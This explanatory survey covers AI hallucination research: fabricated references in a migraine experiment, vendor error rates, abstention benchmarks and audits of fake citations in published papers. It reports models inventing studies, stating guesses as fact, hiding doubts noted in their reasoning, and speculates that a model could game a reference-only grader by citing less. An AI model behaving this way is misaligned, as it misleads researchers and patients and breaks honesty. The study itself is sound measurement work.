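*The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, the 2023 migraine study, is an early case of invented findings that would have mattered to patients. That April, the neurologists Leon Moskatel and Niushen Zhang asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 47 drugs was effective for preventing migraine, and added "Give 3 citations if they exist." It gave no citations for six drugs and three for each of the other 41, leaving 115 references after Moskatel and Zhang removed duplicates. Of these, 76 (66%) were fabricated, 33 (29%) were real and correctly cited, and six (5%) had the title of a real paper with wrong details.

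Some of the fabricated references came with results. One described a 16-week placebo-controlled study of the antidepressant clomipramine in 39 patients, and reported significantly fewer and milder migraines. No such study exists, and its supposed result contradicts the real evidence, since the American Academy of Neurology's guideline recommends against using clomipramine for migraine. Details like the number of patients and the length of the trial make such a summary convincing. ChatGPT attributed 16 invented papers to the journal *Headache* and named the journal's current editor-in-chief as first author of two.

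Moskatel and Zhang included five drugs with no role in migraine as a control. ChatGPT correctly stated that there was no evidence for one of them, the diabetes drug acarbose. It claimed some evidence of benefit for methotrexate and natalizumab, and limited evidence or research for famotidine and ceftriaxone. It fabricated all 12 references for these four drugs. One described a study in which famotidine, a drug for stomach acid, reduced migraines when combined with a painkiller.

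ChatGPT's overall verdicts were better than its references. It called all 14 of the best-supported drugs effective. In random pairs of one drug supported by the guideline or the US regulator and one supported by neither, ChatGPT gave the supported drug the stronger verdict about 79% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 66% to 92%). This fits the expectation that models often get the direction of a result right even when they make up the study. For the 14 best-supported drugs, 26 of 42 references named a real paper, compared with 18 of 81 for the rest.

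Moskatel and Zhang do not give a rate for invented findings. They recorded whether each paper existed and was relevant, but they printed the made-up summaries only as examples and did not count the false statements in them. To count them, someone who knows the field would have to trace every number in every answer.

### Graders who count only references

Checking references alone can reverse the ranking of two answers. Four of the migraine answers show how:

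| Drug | Actual status for preventing migraine | ChatGPT's verdict | Real references, out of 3 | Real and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galcanezumab | Approved in the US | Effective | 3 | 3 |
| Atenolol | Guideline: probably effective | Effective | 0 | 0 |
| Lamotrigine | Guideline recommends against it | Some evidence that it works | 3 | 0 |
| Methotrexate | No role | Some evidence that it works | 0 | 0 |

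A grader who only looked up the references would give full marks to the verdict on lamotrigine, which was wrong, and none to the verdict on atenolol, which was right. Lamotrigine was not an isolated case. Before duplicates were removed, 44 references named a real paper, and 18 of those papers were irrelevant to the question.

A citation is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Min and colleagues found little correlation between citations and factual accuracy in the biographies from Perplexity, which cited sources.

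Prompts can affect whether errors appear in the references or in the claims. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions, and automatically checked the references against three indexes. Stricter demands for citations were associated with a higher rate of invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such demands led more often to unsupported conceptual claims than to fabricated citations. They conclude that the kind of error depends on how the task is set up, and not simply on how hard the topic is.

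The sample is small, with 36 documents from four systems, or about nine per system, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. The finding about references agrees with Naboulsi's much larger experiment, in which asking for citations sharply increased fabrication. The finding about claims needs more caution, because a document with hardly any references has little opportunity to contain fabricated ones. Unsupported claims may be just as common in the documents with strict demands, but less noticeable.

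A grader who counts only false references would prefer documents written without a strict demand for citations, and might conclude that dropping the demand had solved the problem. A model trained on that grader's scores could improve them most easily by citing less while asserting just as much. Its invented findings would then be harder to detect, because a false reference at least gives a suspicious reader something to look up. A grader can avoid this by first identifying which statements need a source, then checking whether each source exists and contains the finding. This is roughly the method of *FActScore*, with the cited paper in place of Wikipedia. It is slow for people, so developers have turned to models as checkers.

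### OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5

The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, gives error rates for long answers that the tested models wrote without browsing. OpenAI took questions about specific things and broad concepts from LongFact, and requests for biographies of notable people from *FActScore*. Its older model o3 listed the relevant factual claims in each answer. Another run of o3 then took the claims ten at a time and used web search to mark each one true, false or unsure.

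The rates below are shares of claims, not of answers. "GPT-5" here means the version that reasons before it answers.

| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, specific things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

OpenAI emphasised the comparison with o3, which made more than five times as many errors as GPT-5. But GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, did slightly better than GPT-5 on both sets of LongFact questions and worse only on biographies, so o3 may have been an unusually poor baseline.

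At an error rate of 3.7% per claim, an answer with 35 claims, about the length of ChatGPT's biographies in 2023, would contain 1.3 false claims on average. If errors were independent, 73% of such answers would contain at least one false claim. At a rate of 1.4%, the share would be 39%. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the true shares should be lower.

These rates also aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3% from 2023, so they don't show that errors have fallen from 42% to 4%. Min and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia alone and counted irrelevant statements against the score. Excluding those statements would have raised ChatGPT's score to roughly 65%. OpenAI checked claims against the web and listed only relevant ones.

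Rates this low depend heavily on the checker. If the true error rate is 1%, a checker that wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred will roughly double the measured rate. OpenAI used a similar model grader on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that it agreed with human judgements 75% of the time. When OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is some reason to trust the grader, but it doesn't show how often both missed an invented result. A checker that searches for a non-existent trial and finds nothing could also reasonably label the claim "unsure". If "unsure" claims don't count as errors, the published rate will leave out some of the inventions that researchers most need to know about.

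The choice of questions probably matters most. On SimpleQA, where each question asks for one particular fact, the same GPT-5 without web access got 55% right and 40% wrong. The error rate is so much higher than 1% because a model writing a long answer can select facts it is likely to get right. It has no such choice when someone asks how many patients a trial enrolled. Specialised research questions leave many facts to the model but also ask for many particular ones, so the LongFact rate is likely to be too optimistic for them.

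References are also hard for models to get right. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reprints part of a *Nature* article in which the AI researcher Akari Asai reports that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations. That was half GPT-4o's rate, although GPT-4o had the lower error rate on LongFact. So the model with the lower general error rate in a developer's figures can still be less reliable on references.

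### System cards since GPT-5

Later hallucination figures measure other things. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's reporting, OpenAI put the average hallucination rate at 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, apparently without browsing. GPT-5's rate here is several times the rate in its system card four months earlier. The model presumably did not get that much worse, so the test must have been harder or the unit different. The improvement from 16.8% to 10.9% may be real, but neither number is comparable with the 1.1% to 3.7% from August.

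By September 2026 OpenAI was using a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It is the only test in the hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists user-flagged cases under hallucinations.

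These conversations come from real use, an advantage over LongFact's machine-written questions. But OpenAI warns that they are especially error-prone, so the absolute rates don't show how often models make errors in ordinary use. The selection may also favour new models, because every conversation in the set is one where an earlier model failed. A new model with the same overall error rate but different weak spots would repeat fewer of the reported errors. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so a wrong capital city will get into such a set much more easily than an invented sample size in a specialised answer.

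According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Review*, Astra cut the hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2%, but without the test conditions, nobody can tell how these figures relate to the rates for GPT-5. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and they mentioned the internal hallucination benchmark. OpenAI also stated in its announcement that its scores were the highest at any effort setting, so a user who doesn't change the setting may get worse results.

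Anthropic's published tests concern short questions more than long answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on factual questions in several languages, the model got 12.1% wrong and was "Unsure" on 55.2%. It therefore answered 44.8% of the questions, and 27% of those answers were wrong. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that on questions answered from memory, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net accuracy score. None of these results measures the share of false statements in a long answer, so they can't show whether Claude invents findings more or less often than GPT-5 did.

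### Guesses stated as facts

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In Newstex's *Why Claude Fable 5 struggles with expert level research*, a specialist describes a similar problem in a discussion with Claude about which priests could perform rituals in a main sanctuary. Claude presented as established fact something that may well have been true but that nobody can know for certain. It also rejected some of the specialist's evidence on spurious grounds and answered other points with hallucinations. This is one person's account of one subject and includes no count of errors, but only someone who knew the evidence well could have noticed that the claim Claude presented as fact was uncertain.

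Checking an answer statement by statement can easily miss a dropped qualification. A historian may write that a rule probably applied only to senior priests, and a model may leave out the "probably". If the checker reduces both versions to "the rule applied only to senior priests", the source appears to support the answer. To catch the change, the checker has to keep the qualification as part of the statement and compare the certainty expressed in the source with that in the answer.

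## Tests of whether models admit what they do not know

In an ordinary conversation, only someone who knows the evidence can tell whether a model should have admitted that it was guessing. Researchers therefore test models with questions whose right response they have settled in advance. These tests follow three designs, and declining to answer means something different in each.

| Kind of question | Example | What an abstention means |
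|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a known answer | What is the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place? | The model can't recall the answer, or isn't sure enough to give it |
| No valid answer | A vet prescribed my dog 5 mg of a drug per kg. How much should I give her? | The model has noticed that the dog's weight is missing, or it abstains a lot |
| About something that doesn't exist | Tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica* | The model has noticed that it doesn't know the name, or it abstains a lot |

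If a question has a known answer, a model should abstain only if it doesn't know that answer, and the score alone can't show whether it knew. Abstaining is always right when a question has no valid answer or asks about something that doesn't exist. But a program that declined every question would get full marks on a test made up only of such questions, so these tests also need questions that a model ought to answer.

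### Hard questions with known answers

AA-Omniscience is one current test of this kind, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept only those that were hard for leading models and had a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

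The models get no search tool or documents. Their instructions tell them to give just the answer, and to make it clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model grader then marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates two main figures from these marks:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

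The net score runs from −100 to 100. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. The hallucination rate excludes the questions the model got right and measures the share of the rest that the model answered wrongly.

The grader counts a response as not attempted if the model admits that it doesn't know and then names a possible answer. One example in the grading instructions names two philosophers who might have proposed a thought experiment, one of whom did. This seems fair, since the reader has been warned, but it means that a response counted as an abstention can still contain a guess.

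In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined every question would have come fourth. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others, added new ones and changed the grader, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the leader's 54 is strong evidence that models have improved.

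### Why the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

On the leaderboard for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to about 22% of the questions. That leaves about 10% that it declined or got partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.)

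The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for the other leading models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | At most 66% | At most 18% | At least 16% | 48 | At most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | 2% to 4% | At least half | At most 46 | 4% |

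Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so it can't be above 46. Together, these figures mean the model got no more than about 48% of the questions right. It gave very few wrong answers, but for at least half of the questions it gave neither a fully correct answer nor a wrong one.

Fable 5.1's rate of 69% is calculated only from the 32% of questions that it did not get right. The rate is high because the model tried to answer most of those questions. Of all the questions it answered outright, it got about three quarters right.

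A high hallucination rate also does not prove that a model is overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and 80% of its answers are right. Under this scoring, it should answer every question, which would give it a net score of 60, higher than any model on the leaderboard. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it never declined a question.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon if there is no penalty, but Carbon is ahead once each wrong answer loses slightly more than half a point. With a penalty of nine points, which suits a reader who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130. But both models might abstain more if their instructions stated that penalty.

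A new model can also improve on the net score while guessing more. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the older version, even though its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. For both to be true, Opus 5 must have answered roughly ten percentage points more of the questions correctly. Some scores also combine answers from two models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the system passed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8.

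Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for a different quantity. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which the models had presumably seen in training. They divided the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, so abstentions did not count. The choice of denominator completely changes the comparison between two of their models:

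| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 4% | 83% |
| Correct | 53% | 9% |
| Wrong | 43% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 45% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 91% | 9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, declined five questions in six, and the answers it gave were wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o's. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, declined only 8% of the questions, and just 19% of its answers were right, compared with 52% of Llama's. If the two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, Llama must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It must also have declined some it would have got right, since Mistral answered 17% of all the questions correctly and Llama only 9%.

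### Taking away the correct option

A model may abstain often because it recognises when it lacks an answer, or because it declines many questions of any kind. To separate the two, the ArcticAbstain benchmark asks the same questions with and without the correct answer among the options (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*).

One team started with research papers on the Arctic, whose findings often hold only for a particular place, season or population. A language model picked out each paper's main finding, and another wrote a question that the finding answers. A third model tried to answer the question from the evidence without seeing the proposed answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. For each of the 194 questions, models wrote four wrong options. The paper had to contradict each of them, because an option it doesn't mention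 might be true.

In one version of each question, the model chose between the correct answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". In the other version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the correct one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort, producing 9,312 responses.

The abstention rates and changes below are as published. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from those rates and the accuracy scores.

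| Model | Right (answer present) | Wrong (answer present) | Abstained (answer present) | Abstained (answer removed) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
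| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Models abstained only 5.05 percentage points more often on average when the correct answer was removed. With the answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%, so abstention depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. After Wilcox and colleagues corrected for running eight tests, the change was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

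When the correct answer was missing from the options, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51.0% of questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 10.3%. These rates were 2.5 and 3.9 points higher, respectively, than when the correct answer was included, and neither difference was significant. A test that used only the version without the correct answer would have been misleading, because Sonnet 5 would have seemed five times better at spotting that no option was right.

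The share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, meaning that the correct answer was missing, is also a poor measure on its own. It was 54% for ChatGPT Astra, while abstaining at random would give 50%. It was 100% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, which never abstained when the correct answer was present. But Terra abstained only about nine times in all, and it chose a wrong option in 98.5% of the responses where every option was wrong.

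One way to judge the size of these changes is to compare them with how often each model had picked the right answer. A model that picks an option because it knows the answer should notice when that answer is missing and abstain. By this standard, ChatGPT Astra should have abstained about 34 percentage points more often, but its abstentions rose by 11 points and its wrong choices rose from 3% of responses to 26%. Fable 5.1's abstentions rose by 11 points out of a possible 45.

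Lucky guesses explain part of the shortfall, since a model that only guessed the right answer has no basis for detecting its removal. If ChatGPT 5.6 Terra spread its guesses evenly over the four answers, its 48% wrong choices imply that another 16% were right by luck. That still leaves about 36% that it seemingly got right without guessing, compared with an increase of 1.5 points. Luck can't explain much of ChatGPT Astra's result, because Astra chose so few wrong answers when the right one was available.

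The models may instead have picked the most plausible option without knowing the finding. A model that knows some Arctic ecology can often reject three options and take the fourth. When the right answer is removed, it can pick the next most plausible option in the same way. This would explain both the good scores with the right answer present and the small changes without it.

### What the Arctic test can't show

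Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct answer is among the options, even if the model does not know it. A model that has never encountered a finding about plankton in the Barents Sea is being honest when it abstains, and a researcher would probably prefer that to a guess. ChatGPT Astra's 63% may therefore include many appropriate abstentions. If each wrong answer lost one point, ChatGPT Astra would score 31 on the questions with a correct option, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which answered nearly all of them, would score about 15.

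Models wrote and verified the questions. No expert checked them, and nobody has measured how many errors remain. If the fourth wrong option is defensible, a model that chooses it has not made a false commitment. Such errors would make models look worse at noticing a missing answer than they are, but they would have to be very common to explain a result like ChatGPT 5.6 Terra's.

The multiple-choice format also differs from most research questions. All the options are wrong, but a model that knows the finding could state it if the question were open. The test is closest to a user asking "which of these three papers introduced the method?" when none of them did. Wilcox and colleagues used only one prompt and one wording of the abstention option, so they can't show how much either affected the rates.

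### Missing information and training to reason

Many questions have no valid answer for reasons other than a bad list of options. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted them into six overlapping groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
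- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background lacks a necessary fact
- the user's meaning is unclear

One study tested 20 models and counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or answered only part of the question. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. On one set of questions with unknown answers, models abstained almost every time they should have, but on MediQ, a medical dataset, some hardly ever did. Size made almost no difference on average among Meta's Llama models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

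Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were less likely to abstain when they should have. They compared two such models with the ordinary chatbots that developers had built them from, which rules out differences in pretraining. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where such training raises accuracy.

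The team made questions in those subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. In an invented example, "A lab has 12 samples and discards 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" Reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. This is a serious fault in research use because the reader may not notice that the answer depends on a number the model supplied.

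Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The team also examined successive stages of training in another family of models, Tülu 3. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention slightly, as expected when "I don't know" can never earn the reward. This effect was seen in only one family, and the main comparison covers only two pairs of models from early 2025, so the results don't show that reasoning has the same effect in every later model. In the Arctic test, all eight models used high reasoning effort, and their abstention rates still ranged from almost zero to well over half.

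The reasoning text often expressed doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but seldom say so. If that is right, at least some failures to abstain come from how a model turns its doubts into an answer, not from a lack of doubts. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention considerably just by adding instructions on when not to answer, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions, but they doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

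### Abstention decided outside the model

A system can also decide when to abstain without asking the language model. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built one for checking scientific claims against supplied evidence, so it doesn't answer from memory. A language model first splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate, smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence, and estimates how likely the sentence is to support or contradict it. The system's confidence is the largest difference between support and contradiction on any essential condition:

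confidence = largest value of |support − contradiction|

If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Raising the threshold makes it answer fewer questions, ideally the ones it is most likely to get right.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and claims from SciFact. They conclude that abstaining matters more than the choice of model and often halves the error rate. On PubMedQA, however, a little abstention made the answers slightly worse for all six models. With GPT-5.2 doing the splitting, 65.0% of the system's answers were wrong when it answered everything, 67.5% when it answered nine questions in ten, and 65.6% when it answered eight in ten. The average error rate with GPT-5.2 over every level of abstention was 46%, so the gains must come when the system abstains on a much larger share of the questions.

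The SciFact results are harder to interpret. In one variant, the team removed the comparison with the evidence, and the system labelled every claim "not enough information". It scored 100%, which is possible only if that was the right label for every claim in the test. The test therefore had no claims that the system should have supported or refuted, and any system that always abstains would get a perfect score on it.

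The comparison between models is also weak evidence of what they know, because the models only split up the claims. On PubMedQA the system was right 55% of the time when the claims were not split, and 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 split them. The study's plot of the error rate against the share of questions answered is more useful, because it shows whether extra abstentions remove more wrong answers than right ones.

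### Names of things that don't exist

Questions about invented things are the clearest case of questions a model can't know the answer to. Bang and colleagues made up animals, plants and medicines by combining parts of real names. *Penapis lusitanica*, for example, ends with a common second part of species names, but no such animal exists. For businesses, products and events, they had language models make up names, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse or a brand of printer called JetPrintIMIO. They then asked other models to describe these things, and counted any description as a hallucination.

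Testers generate new names for each test so that developers can't train a model on the answers. They can easily check a combined species name against a reference list to make sure it isn't real. It is harder to confirm that a bookshop doesn't exist, because a small shop may leave little trace online. A careful model should therefore say that it has no information about the shop rather than claim that the shop doesn't exist.

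This design makes false claims easy to count, but it can't detect excessive caution. A model that declines to discuss any name that was rare in its training data would score very well, but it would also refuse to describe thousands of real species. Bang and colleagues therefore also measured refusals on answerable Wikipedia questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of these, a rate high enough to show excessive caution.

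A model that does well on invented names may still fabricate references. In the test, the user supplies a name and the model only has to recognise that it is unfamiliar. When a researcher asks for a paper on some topic, the topic is real and usually familiar, so nothing in the request indicates that the title will be false. The model produces the false title itself, one token at a time. A closer test would give a model an invented title and author and ask what the paper found.

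### Why a model abstains in one test and not in another

Claude Fable 5.1 abstained in 36% of the Arctic responses where the correct answer was among the options. In AA-Omniscience, it declined or only partly answered about 10% of the questions, even though it was given no options. Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests for a biomedical reference, but for about 36% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining or answering in part.

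Some of the difference may be reasonable. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions right from memory, but only 45% of the Arctic ones even with the answer in view. If it was less sure of the Arctic findings, it should have abstained more often on those questions. The settings also differed, since Artificial Analysis ran it at maximum effort while Wilcox and colleagues used high effort.

The tests also require different abilities, so a model may do well on one and badly on another. Declining a question about an invented animal depends on recognising that the name is unfamiliar. The question about the dog requires the model to recognise that the calculation cannot be done without a weight, which does not depend on recall. The model can reject a list of Arctic findings only if it compares every option with what it has learned and does not settle for the closest.

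Training can also affect abstention differently for different kinds of question. In the Tülu 3 models, the early stages of post-training made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but less often when background information was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions. A model may similarly have learned to decline requests for references, a well-known source of embarrassment, without becoming more careful about findings. Nobody outside the companies can check this without knowing the training data.

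The benchmarks also define abstention differently. An answer with a clear caveat could count as an abstention in AbstentionBench, but in ArcticAbstain the model had to select a particular option. Comparing the rates directly would therefore be a mistake even if the questions were equally hard. A better experiment would ask about the same facts in several ways: as an open question, as multiple choice with and without the correct option, and with a necessary detail missing. Because the facts would be the same, any sharp change in a model's abstention rate between versions would have to come from the form of the question.

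AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to every model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and ArcticAbstain lists abstention as one of the choices. Researchers seldom add anything similar to their own questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such instructions make models abstain more often, so models probably guess more in ordinary use than in these two tests.

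## Audits and surveys: false references in published papers

Experiments measure how often a model invents references when asked for them, but not how many of those references are published. To find out, researchers look up the titles in the reference lists of published papers. Authors and reviewers have had a chance to remove false references before publication, so the results of these audits depend on both how often models invent references and how well people check them.

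### An estimate from 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities) and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. Software searched two large indexes for each title and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and the team repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A search of Google Scholar resolved some of these.

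Some of the remaining references may be real, since a lookup always misses some real works. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took that share as a baseline and counted only the later excess as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had always failed to match and 1.4% fail now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.4%, although nobody can tell which of the unmatched references are fabricated.

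| Archive | Estimated fabrication rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a projection. The data stop in August, and the team assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the total through August comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a random 10% of papers. The published figures are consistent only if the team multiplied the count from that sample by about ten.

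Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative because their software tolerated small differences in titles and ignored wrong authors and years. They also accepted a title that several papers cite, even if they could not find the work. But the method can also make the estimate too high, because it attributes to language models anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. For example, papers from 2025 cite newer works, some of which the indexes may not yet include.

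The link with AI-assisted writing makes this less likely to explain the whole rise. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated fabrication rate correlated at 0.44 with the estimated use of language models in abstracts, and the same pattern held for individual papers. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science.

### Who cites the missing works, and who gets the credit

Most of the affected papers have only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points.

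Small teams and newcomers were more likely to cite works that don't exist. In the three preprint archives, last authors on affected papers had published 62% to 73% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on similar papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. By 2025 their output had largely caught up, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. That may be so, but early-career researchers usually publish more over time even without a model.

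The team also examined the authors named in the false references on arXiv. They were 22% less likely to match any real researcher than authors named in real references. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. They were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points (about 91% instead of 84%). One would expect these results if models build references from the names that appeared most often in their training data.

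Real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors. If a model suggested those too, they could affect scientific credit much more than the false references, which are far fewer. However, the team matched comparison papers by date, field and length of reference list, but not by authors' experience, and newcomers may cite famous people whether or not they use a model.

### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

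Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the experiment with 26 models, published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered about 2.5 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. If the two did not match, and further filters did not account for the mismatch, the software searched four databases for the title. It classed the reference as fabricated if the title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

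The team's software classed 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The team estimated that 91% of these really were, or about 3,700. They published two kinds of rate, which are easy to confuse. As the librarian Aaron Tay points out, the rates per 10,000 papers count fabricated references, so a paper with five of them counts five times, while the "one in" figures count papers with at least one.

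| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| The same, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 4 | 51.3 (last quarter only) | 56.9 |

Fabricated references rose twelvefold from 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, a figure that was widely reported. The share of papers containing them rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025 as a whole, and tenfold by early 2026. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers.

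These rates are far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same library. PubMed Central papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so their estimated fabrication rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the Lancet figure for late 2025. Their estimate for August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years.

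Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team verified 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. Practical Neurology lists as a limitation that the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. The excluded references therefore probably include most of the fabrications. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated how many of its detections were right, but not how many fabrications it missed.

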